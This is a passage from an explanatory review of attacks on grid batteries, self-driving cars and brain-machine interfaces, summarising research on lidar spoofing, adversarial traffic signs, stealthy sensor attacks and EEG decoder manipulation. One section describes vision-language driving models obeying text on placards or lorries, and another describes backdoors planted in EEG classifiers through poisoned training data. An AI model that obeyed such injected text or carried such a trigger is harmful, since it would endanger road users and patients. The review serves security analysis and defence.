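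A hijacked battery that switches from full discharge to full charge changes the balance by twice its rating, so 660 MW of batteries could cause a swing of 1,320 MW if all of them were discharging at full power beforehand. Hijacked batteries also stop protecting the grid. *From Balance to Breach* (Öhrström, Oscarsson and colleagues, 2025) simulated a simplified local grid whose batteries take orders from a cloud service, and found that an attack with 15% of the batteries' power could push the frequency out of its normal range. That percentage doesn't apply to a national grid, where batteries make up a different share of the total power. Centrii nevertheless extrapolated from it for its estimate of 11 batteries for a regional grid.

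Britain plans security rules for companies that control large numbers of such devices, and Maksud and Lakshminarayana suggest using their thresholds to help decide which companies the rules should cover. The limit for a single company would have to be well below 1,000 MW, because an attacker who broke into four companies with 300 MW each would control 1,200 MW.

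## Self-driving cars

Engineers have good equations for a self-driving car itself but none for much of what surrounds it, whereas for a power grid they know the equations and mostly lack the values to put in them. To describe a car's sideways motion, ud din and Ahmed use the standard single-track model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. Its state has four numbers: the direction the car faces, how fast that direction is changing, the angle between that direction and the direction the car moves, and the car's distance from the middle of the lane.

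The longer a heading error lasts, the further the car drifts sideways. At 100 km/h, a car heading 1° off the lane's direction drifts 0.48 m every second and crosses a lane edge 0.9 m away in just under two seconds.

This model does not determine tyre grip or the behaviour of other drivers, and no one has equations that predict the camera image of a street in rain or low sun. Self-driving cars therefore use learned software mainly to perceive the scene and predict what other road users will do, and most attacks on these cars target those two tasks.

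### From a misread object to a crash

Most designs process sensor data in stages. A detector finds objects in each camera image or lidar scan (a cloud of points located by measuring distances with laser pulses). A tracker links the detections over time, a predictor extrapolates each object's path, and a planner chooses the car's own path. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers to work out how an error passes from one stage to the next.

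In one demonstration on recorded driving data, researchers changed the detector's label for a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker handles cars and motorcycles separately, so it dropped the car's track and started a new one. The new track was too short for the predictor to use, so it made no prediction for the car. A planner might then pull out in front of that car, although the demonstration stopped before the planning stage.

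Stages after detection can also stop an error. Trackers keep following an object through an occasional missed detection. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, smooths each object's path and makes no prediction for objects that barely move. Zhang and colleagues note that this would block a published attack that makes a parked car seem about to drive off. A false object also has to appear close to the car's path to cause hard braking, and close objects are the hardest to fake because they fill many pixels and return many lidar points.

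Whether an error causes a collision often depends on braking distance. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, use a braking distance of 20 m at 60 km/h, which corresponds to a deceleration of 6.9 m/s². If the car also takes half a second between first detecting a pedestrian and braking fully, it travels another 8.3 m, so it must detect the pedestrian at least 28.3 m away to stop in time. The table shows what happens if an attack hides the pedestrian until the car is closer.

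| Distance at first sighting | Normal grip | Half the grip |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | stops in time | stops in time |
| 40 m | stops in time | hits at 27 km/h |
| 20 m | hits at 39 km/h | hits at 50 km/h |
| 10 m | hits at 57 km/h | hits at 59 km/h |

At ten images a second, a car that misses a pedestrian in one image travels another 1.7 m before the next. If this happens 40 m from the pedestrian on a road with normal grip, the car can still stop in time. To cause a collision, the attacker has to hide the pedestrian in every image from about 70 m down to 28 m, which is 25 images in a row. If the attack has a 90% chance of working on each image, independently of the others, it has only a 7% chance of working on all 25. At 99% per image, that chance rises to 78%.

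Making a tracker see a false object is easier than hiding a real one if a single sighting is enough for the tracker to accept an object. An attack that works on 10% of images produces at least one false sighting in 25 images 93% of the time. Real trackers usually require several sightings before they accept a new object, which makes hiding easier and faking harder than in this calculation. The calculation also treats images as independent, but consecutive images resemble each other, so successes and failures come in runs.

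### Altered and fake traffic signs

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. For years afterwards, researchers mostly tested such attacks on academic models, often with high success rates. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether those results also held for commercial cars.

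Researchers rebuilt three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector and printed the resulting patterns on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They then drove four popular car models past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, three times for each of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. The attack worked on all three runs in two combinations, both involving stop-sign recognition in the same car, and never worked in the other 28. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

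One likely reason is that many cars keep signs in memory after detecting them. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, covered it for up to a minute and then drove past. Three of the four car models still reacted to the sign. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work the whole time the car could recognise the sign, while a fake sign has to work only once. When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from 50–90% to at most 6.6%, even for an attacker with complete knowledge of the detector.

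Memory can't be the whole explanation, however, because the only car without it resisted every attack, and the only car that the attacks fooled has it. Differences between the cars' detectors probably matter at least as much. The low speed also helped the cars resist the attacks. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 m before a sign, compared with three seconds at 60 km/h, so it has many more chances to recognise the sign.

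In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make patterns that people see as logos or graffiti but the car's software classifies as a traffic sign. The patterns worked against cars from two leading brands 97% of the time. In a simulation of a complete driving system, they caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, while patterns from earlier methods never did. A car with a map of real signs could reject many of these fakes, but it would also need a way to handle real signs that are not yet on the map.

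### Missing and false lidar points

An attacker can interfere with lidar by shining laser light into it. Earlier demonstrations used stationary sensors or vehicles moving at 5 km/h at most. Sato and colleagues drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar at up to 60 km/h along a private road, towards a pedestrian standing 2 m from the lane. They used an automatically aimed laser at the roadside to try to erase the pedestrian from the lidar's data. They made four runs at each of six speeds and tested two commercial lidars with different detection software. The second lidar marks its own pulses to recognise them, so they adapted their attack to this.

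The table compares how often the software missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h under attack with how often it missed the pedestrian without one.

| Distance to pedestrian | First lidar, attack | First lidar, no attack | Second lidar, attack | Second lidar, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |

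With the first lidar, the attack hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was too close to stop. With the second, it made no visible difference between 20 and 30 m, because the software missed the pedestrian half the time even without the attack. The marked pulses may partly explain the weaker effect, but Sato and colleagues attribute it mainly to their device failing to pick up the lidar's signal on some scans, which better equipment could fix.

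They also tested a small vehicle that drove itself with Autoware, another open-source system. It normally stopped 7 m from an inflatable car, but under attack it hit the inflatable car at 5 km/h. In another test, at 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that existed only in the lidar data. No test combined high speed with software in control of the car. A camera that still detected the inflatable car might also have prevented the collision. The false wall required an older lidar with a predictable scanning pattern. Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses at random, which defeats this method.

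*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that a jammed lidar point cloud is close to random noise and holds too little information to recover the scene. It proposes using the full waveform of the returning light instead, before the lidar reduces it to points.

### Misleading a car about its own position

Forged satellite signals can give a car a false position, but the attacker can usually control the error only to within metres. Most self-driving cars combine satellite positions with data from motion sensors, lidar and cameras.

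How well sensor fusion protects a car depends on how accurate its other sensors are at the time of the attack. Suppose a car weights two position estimates in inverse proportion to their error variances. If the satellite position has a standard error of 1 m and the lidar position one of 0.1 m, a false shift of 5 m in the satellite position moves the combined estimate by only 5 cm. On an open road with few landmarks, the lidar's standard error might rise to 2 m, and the same false shift would then move the estimate by 4 m. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that exploits such moments to take a car off the road despite sensor fusion. They give no success rate, and they consider the main obstacle to be that the attacker must keep up the deception continuously.

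Lidar positioning can also be attacked. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack that misled a moving robot about its position over a long route by interfering with its lidar.

The software uses the car's estimated position to place other vehicles on its map, so an error in that estimate also misplaces those vehicles. Using recorded data, Zhang and colleagues shifted the car's estimated position by less than a metre. In one case, the predictor then wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car, although the detector and tracker had worked correctly.

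### Driving models that read text

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text or driving commands. Such a model can understand a handwritten detour sign, which a conventional detector with a fixed list of signs would ignore. But it may also follow text that it should ignore, such as a sentence on a placard or the back of a lorry. This can happen because language models do not strictly separate their designers' rules from instructions that come from the user or the surroundings (Ma, Guo and colleagues, *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, 2026).

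The model may read the placard perfectly and still be wrong to obey it, so more accurate reading does not solve this problem. A car should follow a road worker's sign and ignore a prankster's, even if both carry the same words. Protecting the car's internal network doesn't help either, because the false instruction enters through a working camera. According to the survey, attacks that alter the physical surroundings can keep working across different models and after software updates.

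According to the survey, a model can give a safe answer in words and still produce an unsafe action, so questioning the model is not a sufficient test. A separate collision check would catch a command to drive into a visible obstacle, but not a command to take a wrong turn onto an empty road. These conclusions apply to robots as well as cars. They explain how such attacks work, but not how often one would succeed in traffic.

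### Attacks learned from recorded vehicle data

In the simulation by ud din and Ahmed described earlier, an intruder used only recorded network traffic to push a small electric car out of its lane almost unnoticed.

The car's physics helps explain why the attacker needed no model. In the single-track model, the other three numbers do not depend on the car's position in the lane. If the reported position is wrong by a constant 1 m, the readings exactly match those of an unattacked car that started 1 m further over. By the earlier definition, this error is undetectable once it is in place, whatever the car's mass or tyres. A monitor can catch it only while it builds up, or by comparing the reported position with a second, independent measurement.

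This result affects how manufacturers rate risks. To get a vehicle type approved under UN Regulation No. 155, a manufacturer must show that it manages cybersecurity risks during development, production and later use. ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard for this work, rates an attack by its harm and feasibility. The feasibility score adds up the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment the attacker needs, so a lower score means a more feasible attack. The table shows the ratings for four of the simulated attacks.

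| Attack | Largest sideways error | Highest alarm rate | Effort score | Risk under the standard (1–5) | Risk with detection included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from recordings | 1.25 m | 2.4% | 8 (high feasibility) | 5 | 4.91 |
| Built from secret design data | 1.25 m | 2.2% | 21 (low feasibility) | 3 | 2.96 |
| Replay of old readings | 23 m | 79% | 8 (high feasibility) | 5 | 1.83 |
| Reading frozen at one value | 64 m | 66% | 1 (high feasibility) | 5 | 2.35 |

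An analyst who assumed that a stealthy attacker needs secret design data would rate the risk at 3, although an attacker with only recordings can do the same damage. The standard's calculation also gives the learned attack the same rating as crude attacks that monitors easily detect. The last column shows ud din and Ahmed's proposed correction, which isn't part of the standard. The correction multiplies the part of the risk value above 1 by the share of readings that the best monitor fails to flag.

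Under this correction, an alarm counts as preventing the harm, but an alarm helps only if the car has time and a safe way to respond. The correction lowers the value for freezing the reading from 5 to 2.35, even though the simulated car ended up 64 m off its path.

Alarm rates per reading can also make an attack look stealthier than it is. At 1,000 readings a second, a false alarm rate of 1% means ten false alarms a second, so a usable monitor has to combine many readings. Over the 9.6 seconds of the attack, a rate of 2.4% produces about 230 alarms instead of the usual 96. A monitor that counts alarms might detect the difference, although neighbouring readings are so similar that the extra alarms are weaker evidence than they would be if the readings were independent.

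ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a neural network to produce the false readings. It moved the simulated car 2.51 m off course. On a test rig that connects a simulated truck to real network hardware, it changed the truck's speed by 7.7 km/h.

The paper counts all five of its intrusion detectors as evaded, which overstates the attack's success. The two that watch only the altered signal flagged 0.1% of readings. The three that compare several signals flagged between 23% and 28%, against a normal rate of 1%, which should be enough to raise an alarm. A car has to turn to leave its lane, and the turn shows up in signals that the attacker has not changed. Ud din and colleagues conclude that defenders should check signals against one another.

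### Redundancy, end-to-end learning and test mileage

There are two main views on how to make self-driving cars dependable. One favours several kinds of sensor and a checker that can overrule the learned planner using fixed rules, such as a minimum distance to the car in front. The checker is a safety filter, and its main attraction is that engineers can state what it guarantees and under which assumptions. The other view favours training a single network to turn sensor data into driving commands, and relying on an enormous amount of driving to expose its mistakes. Its supporters can argue that hand-built stages create their own failures, such as the tracker that lost a car because the car's label changed.

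Extra sensors help against attacks, but with only two, an attacker who fools one of them can still either hide a real obstacle or create a false one. If the car brakes whenever either its camera or its lidar reports an obstacle, the attacker has to fool both to hide a pedestrian but only one to create a false one. If the car brakes only when both report an obstacle, fooling one is enough to hide a pedestrian, but creating a false one requires fooling both. With three independent sensors and a majority vote, the attacker has to fool at least two to do either.

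Attackers can also target sensor fusion itself. Zhang and colleagues cite benchmarks in which fusion made cars more robust, but also a physical object that evaded camera and lidar at the same time. In their own demonstration, delaying the lidar data by a second made a fused detector miss a vehicle 10 m ahead. Of the survey's 59 attacks on detection or positioning, researchers had tested only 4 against sensor fusion, so the published success rates are weak evidence about cars that use it.

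Like any safety filter, a rule-based checker also depends on its inputs, so if every sensor misses the pedestrian, it will treat the road as empty. The case for a separate checker still looks stronger where attacks are concerned, because a network trained on ordinary driving has been exposed to few attacks or none, while a rule about distance applies whatever caused the planner's mistake. An end-to-end network that uses several sensors can also be combined with a checker that can override its decisions.

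Test mileage is good evidence about ordinary driving. If a fleet's true rate were one fatal crash per 100 million miles, it would have a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A clean record over that distance therefore supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that the true rate is lower, as long as the software and the roads stay much the same.

Such a record provides almost no information about the danger from attacks. The rate of fatal crashes is roughly h + qc, where h is the rate in ordinary driving, q is the number of attacks per mile and c is the chance that an attack causes a fatal crash. If nobody attacks the test fleet, q is zero, and the record looks the same whether c is 0.1% or 100%. If attacks later occur once every 10 million miles and half of them are fatal, they add five fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is five times the target. q would not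 stay constant either, because an attack that works on one car will probably work on every car with the same sensors and software.

Crash statistics for self-driving fleets usually compare crashes per mile with those of human drivers, and mainly measure h. Regulation No. 155 covers attacks through the manufacturer's process for managing risk, but does not measure c. Measuring c requires deliberate attacks on complete cars. If 300 independent attacks all failed, c would be below 1% with 95% confidence, but only for attacks of the kind tested, and a real attacker would look for another kind.

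## Brain-machine interfaces

A brain-machine interface, or brain-computer interface, turns measurements of brain activity into commands for a device. Electrodes pick up the activity, and a program called a decoder translates it into cursor movements, words or the motion of a limb. The user sees or hears the result and adjusts. Some devices also act on the brain, such as stimulators for Parkinson's disease, which send electrical pulses into it. Newer stimulators adjust the pulses based on the brain activity they measure.

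Electrodes on the scalp record an electroencephalogram (EEG), which requires no surgery but gives a blurred signal. Electrodes on the brain's surface record the summed activity of thousands of neurons, and electrodes inside the cortex can record single neurons. With any type of electrode, the control loop contains two controllers, the decoder and the user, and nobody can read the user's control rule.

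### The Kalman-filter decoder

Many cursor decoders are Kalman filters, the same estimator that the LQG design uses. Let x(t) be the velocity the user intends and y(t) the neurons' firing rates, measured relative to their resting rates. The model is

x(t+1) = A x(t) + w(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + v(t),

where A describes how gradually intentions change and C how strongly each electrode responds to each direction of movement. To fit them, engineers ask the user to aim at targets on a screen, so that they know the intended direction. With W and V as the covariances of w and v, and P as the covariance of the estimation error, the decoder then repeats three steps:

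1. It predicts the velocity as x⁻ = A x̂(t−1), with error covariance P⁻ = A P Aᵀ + W.
2. It computes the gain L = P⁻Cᵀ(C P⁻Cᵀ + V)⁻¹, which is large when the electrodes are precise compared with the prediction.
3. It corrects the prediction to x̂(t) = x⁻ + L(y(t) − C x⁻) and updates P to (I − LC)P⁻.

With one electrode, A = 0.9, C = 2, W = 0.19 and V = 4, the decoder settles at x̂(t) = 0.63 x̂(t−1) + 0.15 y(t). If the neuron's resting rate then rises by 2 and nobody updates the decoder, the cursor drifts at a speed of 0.81 while the user tries to hold it still. This is as fast as it would normally move for an intended speed of 1.

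### What neural-network decoders changed

The Kalman filter assumes that firing rates are proportional to the intended movement. Neural networks do not make this assumption and can learn from months of earlier recordings. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) follows a man paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis who has 256 electrodes in the part of his cortex that controls speech. Replacing his linear cursor decoder with a recurrent neural network cut the average daily calibration time from 16.9 to 9.2 minutes.

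His speech decoder works differently from a Kalman filter. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which of 39 English speech sounds he is trying to make. A language model then finds the most likely words in a 125,000-word vocabulary, and a larger language model chooses among candidate sentences when he finishes. The latest version got 99.2% of the words right when he repeated sentences shown on a screen.

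Everyday conversation was harder. He communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, compared with 6.3 using a head-controlled mouse. By his own strict rating, 53% were exactly right at once, he corrected another 13%, and 26% were mostly right. The sentences averaged about 11 words, so if word errors were independent, getting 53% of sentences exactly right would mean getting roughly 94% of words right. But an older decoder produced most of these sentences, so the gap between the two settings may now be smaller.

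### Implants in 2026

Only about 150 people have such implants, according to The Executive Brief's *Neuronal implants jump from 67 to ~150 people*. In March 2026, China approved the first one for routine use outside trials, according to Platt (2026) in *Government Strategy Is Shaping the Global Brain-Computer Interface Race*. This device, NEO, helps people grasp objects. Isaacs-Thomas (2026) reports in *In a First, China Approves Brain Implant for Commercial Use* that users must be 18 to 60 years old and partially paralysed by a spinal cord injury in the neck.

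In the United States, implants for controlling computers are still experimental. Neuralink, which has had more than 30 participants, announced in November that the Food and Drug Administration had approved its pivotal trial, the late-stage study that could support an application to sell the device (Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). Paradromics, another company, reported in September that its first participant had used her implant to choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren by phone.

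Typing is slower than speech but can also be accurate. Tech Explorist's *New brain implant lets paralyzed patients type with thoughts* describes two people who typed by attempting finger movements, after calibrating the device with as few as 30 sentences. One reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. These results come from one or two people who were chosen for trials and supported by research teams, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of what a typical patient can expect.

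### Signals that drift

An electrode's reading, unlike a voltmeter's in a power grid, may mean something different a week later, because the electrode can shift or degrade, neurons change, and behaviour affects their activity. In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, Wilson, Stein and colleagues measured this change in one participant across 73 sessions over five years.

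They found two kinds of drift. Changes in resting rates push the cursor in a constant direction, as in the one-electrode example. After one to two weeks, the median push was 79% as strong as the average signal the user produced when trying hardest, enough to make control almost impossible. A decoder can remove this push fairly easily by re-estimating the averages. The second kind of drift changes which direction each neuron responds to, so the decoder needs new weights. The typical angle between the best weights for two sets of data was 41° within a session and 71° after one to two weeks.

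The usual remedy is another calibration session, during which the user can't use the device for anything else. Wilson and colleagues instead infer the targets from ordinary use. If the cursor heads steadily towards a corner, the user was probably aiming at something there. A hidden Markov model, which infers a sequence of unseen causes from their effects, estimates the most likely targets and how certain each one is. The algorithm then retrains the decoder, giving more weight to the more certain targets.

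They compared this method with one that matches each day's pattern of neural activity to the previous day's without inferring targets. In a simulation of 60 days, the average time to reach a target was 9.6 seconds with a fixed decoder and 1.5 seconds with either ordinary recalibration or inferred targets. The matching method took about twice as long, because each day's small error carried over into the next. Inferring targets can correct old errors, because a user who sees the cursor going off course steers it back, which reveals the intended target. Inferring targets also outperformed the alternatives in a month of tests with the participant, although its advantage shrank on the last day, when his neural activity had partly returned to its original pattern.

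Drift differs between people and tasks. In Card and colleagues' participant, the pattern of activity during speech stayed similar for more than 18 months on three of the four electrode arrays. *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS* (Ouyang, Walmsley and colleagues, 2026) reports stable decoding over 25 months with electrodes on the brain's surface. But disease can eventually remove the signal, and recalibration cannot recover information that the electrodes no longer receive. *Breakthrough in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Impact Lab, 2024) describes a woman with ALS whose implant worked for years and then became ineffective, probably because her brain was degenerating.

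### When the user and the decoder both learn

Suppose a cursor lands 10 cm to the right of its target because of an unknown constant offset. After each attempt, the user adjusts their aim to correct a fraction p of the error, and the decoder shifts its output to correct a fraction q. The next error is 1 − p − q times the last one. Negative errors in the table are to the left of the target.

| User corrects | Decoder corrects | Factor | Next three errors (cm) |
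|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0.2 | 2, 0.4, 0.1 |
| 0% | 130% | −0.3 | −3, 0.9, −0.3 |
| 80% | 80% | −0.6 | −6, 3.6, −2.2 |
| 80% | 130% | −1.1 | −11, 12.1, −13.3 |

In the last row the errors grow, although either learner alone would have succeeded. If the decoder corrected only 20% of the error, the two together would remove it in one attempt, but the decoder's designer would have to know that this user corrects 80%.

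*Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024) treats the interaction between user and decoder as a game. In its simplest version, the user turns a target τ into a signal Eτ, and the decoder turns this signal into a cursor position DEτ. The user tries to minimise (τ − DEτ)² + λE², and the decoder tries to minimise (τ − DEτ)² + λD², where the λ terms penalise effort. The user repeatedly adjusts E and the decoder repeatedly adjusts D, each in the direction that reduces its own objective, at a speed set by a learning rate.

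Without a penalty on effort, the two learning rates add up, as in the table. Madduri shows that with a target of 1 and a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, each rate has its own limit of 1 near an equilibrium, whatever the other learner does. However, the cursor then stops halfway to the target because both learners reduce their effort. With λ = 0.1, the cursor covers 90% of the distance, but if both learn at the same rate, that rate must stay below 0.56. A designer can therefore accept lower accuracy in exchange for protection against overshooting.

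Madduri tested the predictions on 14 people who steered a cursor with their forearm muscles. They followed the target better when the decoder adapted slowly, and fast adaptation disrupted their own learning. Changing the decoder's effort penalty changed how much effort they made but had no detectable effect on accuracy. Muscle signals are easier to measure than brain activity, so the best learning rates for a brain implant may be quite different.

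Letting both the user and the decoder learn is still worthwhile. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) proved that, under mild assumptions, it can outperform learning with a fixed decoder. In *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026), Amy Orsborn, one of Madduri's supervisors, describes earlier designs as ad hoc and the game as a principled way to plan for two learners.

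Predicting how the whole loop behaves is easier than finding out how the user learns. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, proved that the method used in these experiments, which fits a straight line to the user's responses, cannot in general identify the user's adaptation. Suppose a user's response equals the error, up to a maximum magnitude of 2. With errors of ±4, the fitted slope is 0.5. If a better decoder then keeps errors within ±1, the slope becomes 1, although the user has learned nothing. The method can also miss real adaptation, because a user whose slope rises from 0.8 to 1.2 halfway through a recording can look the same as one whose slope was always 1.

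Waggoner suggests adding random changes to the decoder, which provide the excitation needed to identify any unknown plant. These changes would make the device less accurate for the person relying on it. A model of the joint behaviour of user and decoder may be enough to design a stable decoder, but a claim to have trained the user in a particular way needs the stronger evidence from random changes.

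### False signals in EEG spellers

An EEG speller lets a person choose letters by looking at them. In one common type, the rows and columns of a 6 × 6 grid flash in turn. A voltage bump called the P300 follows about 250 to 500 milliseconds after the letter the user wants lights up. The decoder looks for the row and the column with the strongest bumps.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, showed that a small added signal can make a P300 speller choose any letter an attacker wants. They used the decoder's gradients to find a waveform that makes an ordinary response look like a P300, and added it to recorded EEG after the flashes of the row and column containing the attacker's letter. In recordings from two people, the speller chose that letter more than 90% of the time on average. The added signal had less than a hundredth of the power of the EEG, and random noise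 of the same strength had almost no effect.

The speller flashes each row and column up to 15 times to average out noise. The attack signal is the same every time, so averaging does not weaken it, and more repeats made the attack more successful.

A second type of speller makes 40 characters flicker at different frequencies and looks for the matching rhythm in the EEG. Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on the eight people, out of 35, for whom this speller normally worked best. For six of them, the attack made the speller select the attacker's chosen character 70–100% of the time. The attack succeeded less often for the other two.

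The attacker needed access to the signal path and needed recordings, usually from the same user, to build the waveform. The attack on the flashing grid also needed precise timing, so hiding the timing of the flashes may help defend against it. The experiments used existing recordings, so they could not test whether a user would notice the wrong letters and stop. The drift that degrades decoders would probably also make an attacker's waveform less effective over time.

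An attacker can avoid the timing problem by corrupting the decoder in advance with a backdoor. Meng and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can be done by adding a few EEG recordings to the training data, each containing a brief repeating pulse and all labelled with the same class. The classifier learns to associate the pulse with that class but works normally when the pulse is absent, so an ordinary accuracy test would miss the backdoor.

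### Attacks on implants and stimulators

If an implant's wireless link is unprotected, an intruder could read the signals, change the settings or, in a stimulator, send false commands without having to fool the decoder. Marin and colleagues showed in 2018 that a widely used commercial neurostimulator exchanged messages with its programming device without encryption or authentication, and they demonstrated attacks in the laboratory. Other researchers have simulated how malicious stimulation could disturb networks of neurons, but a simulation cannot establish what a patient would experience.

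There is no publicly documented case of a malicious attack on a patient through a brain implant. The law firm Cooley still called the vulnerabilities theoretical in February 2026 (*When Thoughts Go Digital*). Because so few people use these implants, the lack of documented attacks is weak evidence that the devices are secure.

New implant functions also add connections to outside devices and software. News India Times' *She lost her voice* reports that the Paradromics implant sends its data from a transceiver in the chest to an outside receiver. NTN24's *Neuralink de Elon Musk lanza novedoso chip* (2026) describes a Neuralink prototype that feeds decoded speech directly into phone calls and lets the user activate an AI agent by thinking a phrase. If such an agent could send messages or make purchases, a decoding error or a forged phrase could trigger one the user did not intend, which is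 much more serious than a wrong word on a screen.

### Why defence is harder inside a patient

A safety filter needs a safe fallback command, and for a communication device, producing no output may not be safe. Impact Lab describes a woman whose implant was, for more than three years, her only way to communicate or call her caregiver. Zhang and colleagues warn that if an attack makes a patient give up on a speller, doctors may conclude that the patient cannot communicate at all. Switching off a stimulator can bring back the symptoms it was treating.

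A separate backup helps some users. The participant in Card and colleagues' study also had an eye tracker, which selected large targets faster than his brain-controlled cursor but small ones much more slowly. The woman with the older implant was gradually losing control of her eye tracker, so it would have failed as a backup when she most needed one.

Power and computation are also scarce in a fully implanted device, which has a small battery and must not heat the surrounding tissue. Card and colleagues' system instead used four networked computers on a cart. Its 256 electrodes produced 7.7 million samples a second, which the computers reduced to 25,600 numbers a second for the speech decoder. If an implant did this reduction, it would have 300 times fewer numbers to encrypt and transmit, but the reduction would use power, and an outside monitor could no longer inspect the raw signals.

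Detection needs clean reference data, and collecting it takes the patient's time and energy. Drift also makes the data outdated, so a detector has to either tolerate large changes or repeatedly interrupt the patient when there is no attack.

Automatic recalibration saves time but gives an attacker a way to alter the decoder gradually. Card and colleagues' software keeps an update only if it improves performance on sentences held back from training. This guards against accidental errors, but an attacker who altered all the day's recordings would corrupt the held-back sentences too. The participant's own ratings are also a useful check because he knows what he meant to say, as long as the attacker can't change them. If engineers kept an older decoder and some protected recordings, they could go back to them after an attack.

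### Security rules and recommendations

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattack. A company that applies to sell one must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. It must also provide updates and maintain processes that keep the device secure. For experimental implants in trials, FDA guidance instead recommends a smaller set of security documents.

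The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to follow the state of the art in information security when they develop software, and to specify the security measures a device needs to run as intended, including protection against unauthorised access. Neither the US nor the EU rules set a numerical limit on how far a small false signal may change a decoder's output. Some US states protect neural data, as Cooley notes, but privacy laws mainly govern who may collect and use it.

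*Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues, 2025) recommends that regulators require a way to update implants without surgery, strong authentication for software changes, encryption of data travelling to and from the brain, and as few network connections as possible. Stronger authentication needs an exception for emergencies, because a doctor who has never met the patient may have to adjust or switch off the implant quickly. Marin and colleagues proposed deriving a temporary key from a signal in the patient's body that a doctor at the bedside could measure but a distant attacker could not.
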